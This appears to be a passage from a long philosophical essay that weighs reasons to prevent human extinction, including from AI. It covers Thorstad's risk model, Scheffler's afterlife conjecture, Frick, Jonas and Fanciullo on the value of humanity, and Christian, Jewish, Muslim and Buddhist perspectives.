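Now take a measure that removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later risk. If r is 20% and f is 10%, the risk falls from 20% to 18%. Surviving this century is worth 5v, made up of v for the century itself and 4v for the future beyond it. The calculation is then:

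- without the measure, 0.80 × 5v = 4v;
- with the measure, 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v.

The gain is f × v, or 0.1v here, whatever the level of risk. Surviving the century is worth v/r, and the measure raises the chance of survival by f × r, so r cancels out. Halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving a risk of 2%, because the higher risk lets the measure remove more risk but also makes the expected future shorter. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one extra century.

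On Sagan's numbers, a century contains five billion lives, so 0.1v is 500 million lives. By Sagan's reasoning, cutting the risk by one in a million has the same benefit. In Thorstad's model, it takes a cut of two percentage points, which is 20,000 times larger.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model that would make the measure more valuable. If the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth is worth 100 times the first, the same measure gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, it gains 4.5v. In the original model, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth in every century forever would gain about 0.56v. None of these gains is astronomical. The gains are much larger only when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.02% a century, with value growing with the square of time, the measure gains about five million v.

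AI safety may still be a good use of money. A tenth of the value of a century of human life is a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may still be very valuable. If we combine his model with Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, and assume ten billion lives a century and an overall risk of 20%, each $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.05 lives rather than 100. That is still twice as many as the same money saves through bed nets, but a twofold difference is far too small to rely on when the inputs are guesses. If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord thinks, rather than 0.1%, each $100 saves about 5 lives.

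The objection is easy to take too far. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* calculates that, with a risk of only 0.001% every thousand years, humanity would have less than a 0.005% chance of lasting a billion years. But with that risk humanity would survive for 100 million years on average, ten times as long as Sagan assumed. The expected future is short in Thorstad's model because the risk stays as high as 20% for ever.

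### Whether the danger will pass

Most people who think the risk is high don't expect it to stay high for ever. They think we live in what Sagan called a "time of perils", after humanity has gained the power to destroy itself and before it has learned to control that power. If humanity survives this period, they expect the risk to fall to a low level, and the future could then be very long.

Thorstad works out what this would add. Suppose that the risk is 20% a century for N centuries, counting this one, and then falls for good. A measure that removes a fraction f of this century's risk gains

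f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

where S is the value of the future once the danger has passed. The first part is never more than v. The second can be very large, but it shrinks by a fifth with each extra century of danger, because humanity is less likely to survive long enough to benefit. For a 10% cut in this century's risk, the gains are:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
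|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| **0.1%** | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| **0.01%** | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Humanity could expect to survive for about as long as Sagan's ten million years only if the later risk of extinction fell to about 1 in 100,000 per century. If the dangerous period lasted two centuries, the gain would then be about 1,600v. So the reply works if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low.

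This can affect people's decisions even if they aren't sure of it. If someone thinks there is a one in ten chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20%, the expected gain is still about 16v. Thorstad's argument is therefore most effective against someone who thinks a lasting fall in risk is extremely unlikely. He shows that the usual reasons for expecting such a fall are weak, but not that it is extremely unlikely.

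Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad complains that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. If nations acted as one, for instance, they would stop ignoring the harm to each other's citizens, but India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's population, so this would multiply the number of people each cares about by less than seven.

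Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety, and the risk should rise for a while and then fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the reply, but doubts that it fits AI or engineered pandemics, because the risk in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption rather than new technology. The result also depends on societies spending the right amount on safety, and people who worry about existential risk usually complain that societies don't.

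Settling other planets would help protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all the natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably take over a colony on Mars easily as well.

### How far the reply depends on safe AI

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance because a single system gains enough control to manage every other risk. This possibility matters most for AI safety because it could happen soon and last a long time. Greaves and MacAskill describe a ruling superintelligence that watches every part of society, copies itself and never ages. Such a system might keep the risk very low for as long as civilisation exists.

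If safe AI would also protect people from every other extinction risk, then making AI safe is worth far more than removing any other risk of the same size. But AI systems would then have to do much more than avoid killing everyone. They would have to prevent wars, engineered plagues and attacks by other AI systems for thousands of centuries. An AI that obeyed its users perfectly might instead increase the danger by helping some of them build new weapons. A system powerful enough to remove every danger could also keep a tyrant's ideology in place for ever, and a longer future might then be no better.

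People who want nobody to build superintelligence can't count on it to end the danger, so they need another reason to expect the risk to fall. Perhaps institutions strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban could also control other dangerous technologies, but they would have to last a very long time.

The same point changes Bostrom's calculation about delay. Ord puts the total risk for the century at one in six, including 10% from AI, which leaves about 7% from everything else, or roughly 0.7% every ten years. If safe AI would end those other dangers, a ten-year pause exposes humanity to them for ten years longer. To be worthwhile, the pause would have to lower the risk from AI from 10% to about 9.3% or less. That is a far larger reduction than the 1 in 100 million Bostrom's calculation requires, though a pause that gave researchers time to solve a serious problem could easily achieve it.

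### Whether humanity would recover from a smaller disaster

The argument from future lives usually treats extinction as far worse than disasters that leave survivors, because survivors can rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden question this ranking in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.

They divide the share of future lives that a disaster prevents by the share of present people it kills. For extinction, both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If a disaster kills 10% of people and the population later returns to its old path, it prevents much less than 10% of future lives, so the ratio is well below 1. If the population instead stays 10% smaller forever, the disaster prevents 10% of future lives and the ratio is again 1. On Sagan's figures, a disaster with this permanent effect would kill 500 million people and prevent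 50 trillion future lives.

Whether the population recovers depends on how people decide how many children to have. Alexandrie and Eden examine three standard population models. If a pandemic killed people but left buildings and machines intact, only the model based on Thomas Malthus clearly predicts a recovery, because each survivor would have more resources and so have more children. If a disaster destroyed people, equipment and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three models predicts a recovery, because the size of the economy doesn't affect how many children people have in these models, as Alexandrie explains in a summary of the chapter.

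Extinction remains just as bad, but someone who cares about future people may have just as much reason, for each present life at stake, to prevent disasters that kill 10% of humanity. We can learn little from the models, though, about a population limited by something other than fertility. If humanity eventually fills all the space available to it, on Earth or beyond, an early loss of 10% would make little difference to the final number of people. An AI takeover would also differ from the disasters in these models because the survivors might not be free to rebuild.

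### Whether gains to living people could make up for the loss

If extinction is bad only because it prevents good lives, a large enough benefit to people now alive could make up for it. Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that anyone who judges acts purely by their outcomes should accept this. He imagines a travelling salesman from another planet who offers humanity a pill that gives everyone alive the best life possible but makes them infertile. The salesman will supply it only if everybody agrees. They all take it and live wonderfully, and humanity ends when they die.

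If humanity would otherwise have lasted only a few more centuries, Da Silva thinks the world with the pill could easily contain more wellbeing. If it would have lasted millions of years, the pill would have to be much better. He admits that human bodies and minds probably couldn't enjoy enough to make up for losing all that time. But a pill that raised people far beyond their present limits might make up for it, and he thinks humanity would then make no mistake in taking it.

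The benefit needed to make up for extinction depends on how long the future would have been. To make up for the loss of Sagan's 500 trillion people, each of the eight billion people now alive would have to gain the wellbeing of 62,500 ordinary lives. In Thorstad's model with a constant risk of 20%, the expected future after this century is worth 3.2 centuries, so a gain of about three lifetimes each would be enough. A person who expects humanity to die out soon anyway should therefore be far more willing to trade its future for benefits now.

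The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks it would be terrible to take a pill that gave everyone wonderful lives of 120 years but led to the end of humanity, even if everyone who took it was better off. Da Silva suspects that many people would change their minds if the benefit were large enough, and some surely would. Those who still refused would have to believe that something other than total wellbeing matters, such as humanity's survival for its own sake.

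Da Silva also points out that most of us don't think the death of the last person on Earth would be worse than the death of the person before, even though the last death completes the extinction. He takes this as a sign that extinction adds nothing bad of its own. But someone who mourns the lost future can agree about the two deaths, because by the time only one person is left, nobody can have children and the future is already lost.

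## The view that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake

Several philosophers have tried to explain, without appealing to religion, what extinction would destroy besides wellbeing.

One reason to look for an explanation is that people's feelings about the future don't follow its total happiness. In an argument outlined by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton observes that losing a utopian future seems terrible and losing a dystopian one doesn't, even though the dystopia may contain more happiness. A utopia of a billion people with a happiness of 90 each has a total of 90 billion, while a dystopia of a hundred billion people with a happiness of 1 each has a total of 100 billion. Someone who looks only at totals should regret losing the dystopia more, but few people would.

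### Valuing humanity as people value a painting or a species

Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake and not as a means. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has value of this kind. In outline:

1. Humanity has final value, as cultures, great works of art and wonders of nature do.
2. Anyone who responds properly to a thing with final value will be inclined to keep it in existence.
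3. People therefore have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

This is different from a reason to maximise the number of happy lives, and Frick treats reasons to create people as a separate matter. Someone who values tigers wants the species to survive and thrive, but doesn't have to want as many tigers as the Earth can feed. Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state", and accepts that the reason to preserve it would probably give way if people's lives were not worth living.

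The first step is the hardest to defend. A sceptic can say that paintings are valuable only because people enjoy them, and that things have value only for what they do for someone. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley challenged this idea by imagining the last man on Earth, who sets about destroying every other living thing before he dies. No other human will be worse off, but most of us feel that he is doing something wrong. The example only partly supports Frick, because the last man harms the animals he kills. If he burns down the Louvre instead, nobody loses anything, and it is less obvious that he does wrong.

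G. A. Cohen's defense of one kind of conservatism supports the second step. He thought people have reason to keep the particular valuable things that already exist. Suppose a museum could destroy a good painting and get a slightly better one in exchange. The trade would raise the total value of its collection, but most curators would refuse. Cohen thought refusing was reasonable, though he allowed that a replacement could be so much better that the museum should accept it.

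Cohen's conservatism explains why losing something that exists can seem worse than never having had it. Few people regret, for example, that no civilisation arose on Mars. Cohen's view also favours keeping humanity over replacing it with a slightly better species. But it gives no reason to create valuable things that have never existed, so it can't support a duty to fill the galaxy with people.

### Keeping moral responsibility in the world

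Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the dangers of technology, thought humanity was valuable because humans can take responsibility for what they do. As far as anyone knows, no other creature can. If humans died out, nobody would be left who could act rightly or wrongly. Jonas thought people must preserve this capacity before anything else, since all their other duties depend on it. His rule, in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), was to act so that the effects are "not destructive of the future possibility" of genuine human life. In his view, people owe this to the idea of humanity, not to future individuals.

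But parents' duties to their children don't imply a duty to have children. Similarly, all duties would disappear along with humanity, but that doesn't prove that anyone has a duty to keep humanity going. Jonas also has to assume that a world with responsible beings is better than one without them. This is plausible if they use their freedom well, because they can relieve suffering that no other animal could, but they are also the only creatures that can commit crimes.

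Ord (2020), in *Existential risk*, a chapter of *The Precipice*, argues that if there is no other intelligent life, humans may be the only beings anywhere who will ever choose between right and wrong. Their extinction would then end morality everywhere, not just on Earth. Nobody knows whether humans are alone, so this reason deserves less weight the more likely it is that they aren't.

But being the only one of its kind doesn't make a thing valuable. If Earth had the universe's only case of some painful disease, that would be no reason to preserve the disease. Humanity's cosmic significance can make its loss worse only if humanity already has value for some other reason.

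### What the living owe to the dead

Ord also thinks that letting humanity end would betray the past. People now alive have inherited the farming, medicine, languages and laws that earlier generations developed. They can't give anything back to the dead, but they can pass on what they received. Extinction would end every tradition that earlier generations kept alive.

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that extinction would wrong particular people, even if everyone alive agreed to it:

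1. Many people in the past gave up life, limb or livelihood for the good of posterity.
2. If the living cause humanity to go extinct, they make those sacrifices less worthwhile.
3. Doing this to people's sacrifices wrongs them.

This would give Finneron-Burns's contractualism an objection it seemed to lack. Perhaps the dead can complain if everyone freely decides to stop having children, even though the unborn can't.

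Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If a soldier died fighting the Nazis so that his grandchildren could live in freedom, they have already had that freedom, and extinction now wouldn't undo it. If the living must instead keep adding to the benefits for as long as they can, that is a heavy demand on them. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that people benefit from coming into existence.

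Kaczmarek and Beard have since answered that a sacrifice creates a kind of trust, in which those who benefit take on a duty to get as much value from it as possible. That would explain where the duty comes from, but it makes the duty implausibly demanding. A woman whose parents went without holidays to buy her a house probably shouldn't burn it down, but few people think she has to rent out every spare room.

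Ord offers a further reason by suggesting that humanity as a whole can have virtues and vices, as a person can. If it risks its entire future to get some new technology a few years sooner, it lacks patience and prudence. This is true even if the gamble succeeds, just as a drunk driver is reckless even if he gets home safely. But the driver is reckless because he might have killed someone, and humanity is imprudent only if it has something worth protecting. The appeal to virtue therefore depends on one of the other reasons. It also gives us no objection to a calm and unanimous decision to stop having children.

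### Scheffler's doomsday and infertility scenarios

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) starts from what living people care about. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die.

Most people would mind the collision, even though it wouldn't shorten their lives and they wouldn't be there to see it. They must therefore care about things other than their own experiences. Few would add up the joy and suffering that the collision would end to decide whether it was bad on balance. Scheffler takes this as a sign that, beyond the best total outcome, they want the particular people and things they love to last.

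Many of their activities would also seem less worthwhile. A cure for cancer may be decades away, and its value would come mainly from helping large numbers of people over a long time, so a researcher who knew about the asteroid would have little reason to carry on. The same applies to political reform, new buildings and efforts to keep a tradition going. Scheffler notes that people happily work on such projects even when they expect to die before seeing the results, so the prospect of everyone else's death would make the work seem pointless in a way that the prospect of their own does not.

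The asteroid also kills people's children and friends, which alone would horrify them. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, but humanity will end when the youngest people grow old and die. James describes a world of depression and apathy, where even sex, food and music lose much of their appeal. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, and he calls this the afterlife conjecture.

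He notes that everyone now alive will die before very long, yet no government treats this as an emergency. People in the infertile world live just as long, and the only difference is that nobody comes after them. If they would see this as a catastrophe, then in some respects the arrival of strangers who don't yet exist matters more to them than their own survival.

Less surprising explanations are that people in the infertile world might be in shock because they had expected humanity to continue, or might be afraid of growing old with nobody to look after them. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably never have gained much confidence in their activities. He also finds it incredible that robot carers would make everyone calm about the end of humanity. In *Death and the Afterlife*, a Boston Review piece on the book of the lectures, Mark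 Johnston agrees that such demoralisation is understandable whatever people feel about their own deaths.

Scheffler admits that all this is conjecture. It would be hard to test on people who expect AI to kill everyone soon, because their despair could come from expecting their own deaths or from expecting humanity's end.

### Whether activities would really lose their value

People in the infertile world might be wrong to lose heart. Scheffler therefore distinguishes three claims: that their activities would matter less to them, that the activities would actually be less valuable, and that people would have less reason to care about them. The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the first.

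To show that people tacitly accept the other two claims as well, Scheffler imagines a drug that makes them believe, falsely, that humanity will continue. They would feel better after taking it, but he expects that before taking it they would think only actual successors, not the drug, could restore the value of their work.

This matters even if an AI system kills everyone too quickly for anyone to despair. If the value of present activities depends on people existing later, much of what people did in the years before the extinction was worth less than they thought, even though they never found out.

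This seems right about cancer research, which would not achieve its purpose. Scheffler is less sure about a historian's research, and he allows that some things would still matter. People would still want relief from severe pain, and they would probably still value their friends. Moves within a game, such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly board, would have as much point as before.

Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, had already argued that claims of this kind are greatly exaggerated. He thinks people who judge their efforts by reasonable standards can find them worthwhile however long humanity lasts. A nurse who eases a patient's pain does something good even if nobody is alive a century later. Trisel's argument is convincing for nursing and much else in daily life, but it doesn't apply to projects whose whole purpose lies in the future.

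Scheffler's argument rests on how the lives of people now alive depend on future people, not on a duty to future people or on the number of lives they would lose, which Sagan counted. Even someone who thinks nobody can have a claim to be born could therefore regret a painless end to humanity. Scheffler also thinks the existence of future people matters to us in its own right, not only for its effect on the living. His later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) adds that the value of humanity gives people a reason to continue the chain of generations whatever their personal attachments, which brings him close to Frick.

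### Fanciullo's challenge

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, groups several of these ideas as "additional value views" because they give humanity's survival some value beyond the welfare of future people. He objects that their supporters can't say how much additional value it has.

Fanciullo starts with two futures. In one, every life is barely worth living, and survival is better than extinction. In the other, every life falls just short of being worth living, and he presumes that extinction is better. He then changes the first future into the second, one life at a time. At some point survival stops being better than extinction, and he asks where.

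Suppose there will be 1,000 future people, that each life is worth either +1 or −1, and that extinction is worth zero. If only welfare counts, the change comes at 500 good lives and 500 bad ones. Someone who believes in an additional value has two main options:

- **The value disappears when total welfare is negative.** Extinction is then better as soon as there are 499 good lives and 501 bad ones. The additional value changes the verdict only when good and bad lives balance exactly, so Fanciullo concludes that it must be tiny.
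- **The value can outweigh some bad lives.** If it is worth 100, the change comes at 450 good lives and 550 bad ones. But there seems to be no principled reason to choose 100 rather than 20 or 300.

Fanciullo also considers the reply that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good, just as neither Bach nor Einstein may have been the greater genius. But the range of such futures must still end somewhere, and he thinks any choice of endpoint would be just as arbitrary.

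The charge of arbitrariness would count against almost anyone who values more than one thing. Most people think a city should spend some money to save a medieval cathedral, but shouldn't let thousands of people starve to do so. They can't name the exact sum at which they would change their minds, but the cathedral may still be valuable. Similarly, people who count only welfare can't say exactly where a life stops being worth living. Fanciullo accepts that he hasn't proved additional value views false. Humanity's value might have a definite size that nobody knows.

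His claim that the value must be tiny doesn't follow. Suppose humanity's survival is worth an extra 1,000 units of value whenever total welfare isn't negative, and the welfare of future people is worth 10. Extinction would then destroy 1,010 units rather than 10. Survival is better than extinction with or without the extra value, but the extra value makes it worth about a hundred times as much effort to secure.

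This reply also has an odd consequence, because making one life slightly worse could push the total below zero and remove the whole 1,000. To avoid this, the additional value would have to shrink gradually as lives got worse, and someone would have to say how fast. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo argues that recent objections succeed against views on which humanity has additional value unconditionally, but not against many views on which it has that value only under certain conditions. He thinks the conditional views still face a challenge.

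Uncertainty about how large this value is remains a serious practical problem. Someone can be sure that humanity matters for its own sake and still have no idea how much money a government should spend to preserve it.

### Why it matters that the end comes later

Humanity will die out some day whatever anyone does. In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that it makes no difference from an impersonal point of view whether this happens sooner or later.

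People who judge outcomes by total happiness can say that later extinction is better because it leaves time for more good lives. Frick can't give this reason. If extra people don't make humanity more valuable, it is unclear why extra centuries should.

Cohen's conservatism suggests another answer, which is that people could have a reason to preserve humanity at every moment it exists, without having to show that a longer history is worth more in total. Similarly, a museum has reason to restore a fresco today even though it will eventually crumble, and it will have the same reason next year.

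*Unfinished Business* develops a different answer, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett first proposed: if humanity went extinct any time soon, it would leave important business unfinished. Completing a scientific theory of the universe might be an example. This explains why an end in this century would be worse than an end in a million years, but it would no longer be a reason to preserve humanity once the business was finished.

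Lenman thinks people have good reasons to want humanity to end later rather than sooner, but that these reasons are each generation's own. People want successors who will remember them and value their work. He adds that this wish should give way if the successors would suffer badly.

The philosopher Toby Handfield likewise thinks that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He expects that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, so our descendants may face a tragic choice.

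Scheffler discusses the same puzzle through a scene in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*. Nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. If it were due soon after Alvy's death, Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point. People don't seem to need humanity to last forever, only for a long and indefinite time after they die. Scheffler isn't sure that they have a reason for this distinction. He suspects that they can't fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters.

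Johnston extended the problem by comparing Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's projects get their value from the next generation, the last generation's projects have none, and so the projects of every earlier generation might have none either. But this follows only if the value of people's projects depends entirely on the next generation. The last people could still enjoy friendship and relief from pain, and the people before them could still do them some good.

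### How much these reasons justify

Most of these reasons don't become stronger as the number of future people increases. They differ more over how long humanity has to last:

| Reason to preserve humanity | Stronger if there are more people? | Stronger if humanity lasts longer? |
|---|---|---|
| **Final value** (Frick, Cohen) | No, as long as humanity flourishes | Unclear, but there is always a reason not to end it now |
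| **Moral responsibility** (Jonas) | No | No, but people must never destroy it |
| **Cosmic significance** (Ord) | No | Unclear |
| **Sacrifices of the dead** (Kaczmarek and Beard) | Yes, if the living must get the most value from them | Yes, on the same condition |
| **Value of present activities** (Scheffler) | No | Yes, up to a long time after people now alive have died |
| **Unfinished business** (Bennett) | No | Yes, until it is finished |

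Someone might think that humanity's survival is worth as much as ten billion lives, on top of the lives of the eight billion people now alive. Extinction would then be as bad as 18 billion deaths. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures for AI, each $100 lowers the risk by one in a trillion, which is worth 0.018 lives. The same $100 spent on bed nets saves slightly more, 0.025 lives. If the risk from AI is 10% rather than 0.1%, and the same money removes the same fraction of it, each $100 is worth 1.8 lives, or 72 times as much as bed nets. This person should put AI safety well ahead of bed nets if the risk is high, but not if it is very low. The ten billion is an arbitrary figure, which is what Fanciullo complains about, but a bounded value of roughly this size leads to much less extreme conclusions than counting 10²⁴ future lives.

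The reasons also favour different kinds of protection. A refuge for a few thousand people could preserve nearly everything Frick and Jonas care about, provided the survivors could rebuild a decent life. A disaster that left humanity permanently 10% smaller might hardly affect humanity's final value, however many future lives it prevented.

A reason that doesn't depend on numbers can still outrank all others. Jonas held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, whatever the potential gain. Anyone who followed him would have to oppose building superintelligence as long as it carried a real risk of extinction, even if it would probably cure every disease. Taken literally, his rule would forbid even a one-in-a-trillion risk, and almost any powerful technology might carry one. To be usable, the rule needs a threshold for acceptable risk, which Jonas's argument about responsibility doesn't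 supply.

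## Religious reasons, and whether secular reasons can stand without them

Frick, Jonas and Ord tried to give reasons for preserving humanity that don't depend on God. Believers have much older explanations, in which humans matter because God made them for a purpose. Some believers add that no other explanation works, so anyone who gives up belief in God must also give up the claim that humanity ought to survive.

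### Three arguments from Thomas Aquinas

Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, asks how much Christians should care about preventing extinction. He starts from the ideas of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who shaped much of Catholic teaching. He considers only extinction that humans cause themselves and that leaves no other intelligence to replace them.

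Utilitarians could explain why extinction would be bad by counting the future lives it would prevent, as Sagan did. Riedener, making a Christian case, looks for something wrong with extinction itself. He doesn't rest the case on the number of future lives, because he suspects that Christian love is more about making people happy than about creating happy people. He also leaves aside the wrong of killing the last generation, because that wrong doesn't depend on their being the last. He finds three arguments in Aquinas.

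One religious reason comes from natural law. Aquinas believed that people can learn what God wants of them from their natural inclinations to stay alive, to have and bring up children, and to seek the truth, above all about God. He thought some people could stay celibate, but that humanity as a whole has a duty to have children. If humanity wiped itself out, it would permanently fail in that duty and in everything else God wants of it, since nobody can seek the truth without being alive.

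This argument condemns even a painless end to humanity in which everyone freely stops having children, which neither contractualists nor equivalence theorists can easily do. But it infers God's wishes from natural human inclinations, which also include greed and revenge, so someone has to decide which inclinations reveal God's plan. Riedener prefers a liberal reading that doesn't forbid contraception or same-sex relationships, and he thinks any plausible reading would still forbid a species to eradicate itself. Christians haven't always agreed. Paul seems to have thought it best if everyone were celibate, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered having children evil.

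Another argument is about pride, which Aquinas thought the gravest of sins. Proud people want powers that belong to God, including the power to decide who lives and who dies. If people built an AI system they couldn't control and it killed everyone, they would have badly overrated their own mastery and, in effect, made a life-and-death decision for the whole species. This would be pride even if nobody intended the deaths. The argument resembles Ord's complaint that a reckless humanity lacks prudence, but it adds that humanity had no right to take the gamble. Its weakness is that doctors, judges and generals also make life-and-death decisions, so a theologian has to explain which of them overstep.

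The last argument is that humans are the most valuable things in the physical world. Aquinas thought that only humans, among creatures with bodies, can know God, and that this is what it means for them to be made in God's image. For him, a world of flourishing societies differs in kind from a world with one lizard enjoying the sun, whereas for utilitarians it differs only in degree. On Aquinas's view, a universe without humans would be less perfect than the one God created.

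The comparison with the lizard exaggerates the loss, at least given Aquinas's own beliefs. He thought angels bear God's image even more fully than humans do, so human extinction would remove only the bearers of that image who have bodies. Christians can still think this a terrible loss, especially because they believe God took human form in Jesus.

Riedener lists AI among the technologies that might destroy humanity, but it fits his argument awkwardly because he considers only extinction without a successor, and a superintelligence that killed everyone would probably still exist afterwards. The natural law argument would still apply because people would have no more children, and so would the argument about pride, because they would have lost control of their own invention. The argument about God's image would depend on whether a machine could know God, and he leaves questions of that kind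 open.

### A duty that charity can't offset

Nobody who builds AI intends to kill everyone, and Aquinas thought intentions matter. Under his doctrine of double effect, people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but don't intend, as when someone kills an attacker in self-defence. But the harm must be proportionate to the good they are aiming at, and they must have no safer way to achieve it. A driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a meeting does wrong even without intending to kill anyone, and Riedener thinks humanity is now behaving like that driver.

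He has to correct Aquinas on one point, the claim that bad consequences don't make an action worse if they follow from it only by accident and seldom. That can't be right, because it is wrong to throw stones off a cliff above a path even if they kill someone only 5% of the time. A modern Thomist would multiply the badness of the harm by its probability.

Riedener argues that reducing extinction risk is therefore a duty not to do harm, rather than a form of charity. Christians may favour those close to them when they give to charity, but they may not discount a killing because it will happen in a thousand years. Nor can they make up for endangering humanity by being generous to the poor. But the duty doesn't justify wrongdoing. A Thomist would have to refuse to murder an innocent scientist even if it would lower the risk, whereas a utilitarian might have to do it.

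The duty is less strict than this makes it sound. A risky technology violates it only if the harm is out of proportion to the good, so the cures and wealth that AI might bring still have to be weighed. Riedener replies that safety measures would hardly reduce those benefits. That is plausible for testing and research, but not for the indefinite halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. To judge such a halt, a Thomist would have to compare the benefits forgone with the loss of God's image from the physical world, and Aquinas gives no way to measure that loss.

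It is also unclear who has this duty. A parish priest who never thinks about AI isn't endangering anybody. Riedener treats humanity as a single agent that may be about to destroy itself and whose living members can take precautions, but he admits that this is controversial. Without that assumption, his argument still applies fully to AI developers and the governments that regulate them, but it gives an ordinary churchgoer much less reason to donate to AI safety instead of disaster relief.

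### What Pope Leo XIV has taught about AI

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of an encyclical, a papal letter that sets out Catholic teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) begins by declaring that God created humanity in all its grandeur and that humanity must now decide whether to build a new Tower of Babel. In the biblical story, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven, and God scatters them. The comparison suggests the same worry about pride that Riedener found in Aquinas.

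In his encyclical, Leo XIV bases the worth of human beings on their being made in the image of God, and moves from there to their equal dignity and their rights. He describes AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and discusses who should be responsible for it, how it affects truth, work and freedom, and how it is used in weapons. He also discusses transhumanism and posthumanism, the hope that technology will improve human beings or take them beyond their present nature. No section is about human extinction.

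That leaves Catholics to work out for themselves how bad extinction would be. If every person bears God's image, killing eight billion people is an enormous wrong, which supports the case based on the deaths of people now alive. But the people of future centuries have not yet been conceived, so they have no dignity to violate. A Catholic who thinks the end of the species would be a loss beyond those deaths needs another premise, such as Aquinas's belief that creation would be less perfect without humans.

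In September 2026, Leo renewed his warnings about AI at a Vatican meeting, which The News International covered in *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026). Despite its headline, the article puts autonomous warfare and unchecked automation first among the dangers, rather than human extinction. Four days later, on a flight home from France, Leo told reporters that he was not "in panic mode" about an AI catastrophe but that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not ‘in panic mode’ about an A.I. catastrophe*).

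### Judaism, Islam and Buddhism

Jews and Christians share the command in Genesis to be fruitful and multiply. Jeremy Cohen traced its ancient and medieval history in *Be Fertile and Increase, Fill the Earth and Master It* (1989). In the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from around 200 CE, the rabbis discuss a man who is half slave and half free, and who therefore can marry neither a slave nor a free woman. They rule that his master must free him, because Isaiah taught that God formed the earth for people to live in.

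In the Talmud, a later collection of rabbinic debate, a rabbi called Ben Azzai compares refusing to have children to shedding blood. When his colleagues point out that he has none, he answers that he is in love with study and that others can keep the world going. Like Aquinas, he thinks humanity can fulfil the duty without everyone taking part.

The Talmud also records a debate between two schools about whether it would have been better if God had never created humans. After two and a half years they voted that it would, but added that since humans do exist, people should examine their conduct. They did not conclude from this that humanity should end.

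In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a deputy on earth, and they object that humans will spread corruption and shed blood. In another passage God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which are afraid to accept it, and humans take it on. In *Major Themes of the Qur'an* (1980), the Pakistani-born scholar Fazlur Rahman interpreted this trust as the task of creating a moral order on earth. If people destroyed themselves through recklessness, they would abandon this task and prove the angels right. The idea is close to Jonas's, except that here people are responsible to God.

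Buddhists have less reason to value the species as such. They don't believe in a creator who made humans for a purpose, and they expect beings to be reborn in many other realms and worlds. Peter Harvey explains in *An Introduction to Buddhist Ethics* (2000) that human life is precious to them because it offers a rare opportunity to make progress towards liberation from suffering. An early Buddhist text compares the chance of a human birth to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, will put its head through a ring drifting on the ocean.

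Another early discourse describes something close to extinction. Morals decline until people live for only ten years, and for seven days they hunt each other like animals. A few hide in forests and caves, come out afterwards, and agree to stop killing. Their descendants live longer and longer, and eventually a new Buddha appears. A Buddhist who takes this seriously has reason to expect human life to recover from terrible disasters. The killing would still break the most basic Buddhist precept and deprive billions of people of their rare opportunity.

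### If God decides when history ends

Someone who trusts God might see no need to manage the risk of extinction. Aquinas taught that God knows everything, can do anything that is logically possible, and loves everything he has made. Such a God might not let humanity die out, or might let it happen only if that were for the best.

Riedener answers with the example of road accidents. Christians believe that God watches over the roads too, but they still stop at red lights and check their brakes. Their faith may console them whatever happens, but they can't infer from it what will happen, and they still have to take care. In a similar Muslim teaching, a man asks Muhammad whether to tie up his camel or leave it loose and trust in God, and Muhammad tells him to tie it and trust in God.

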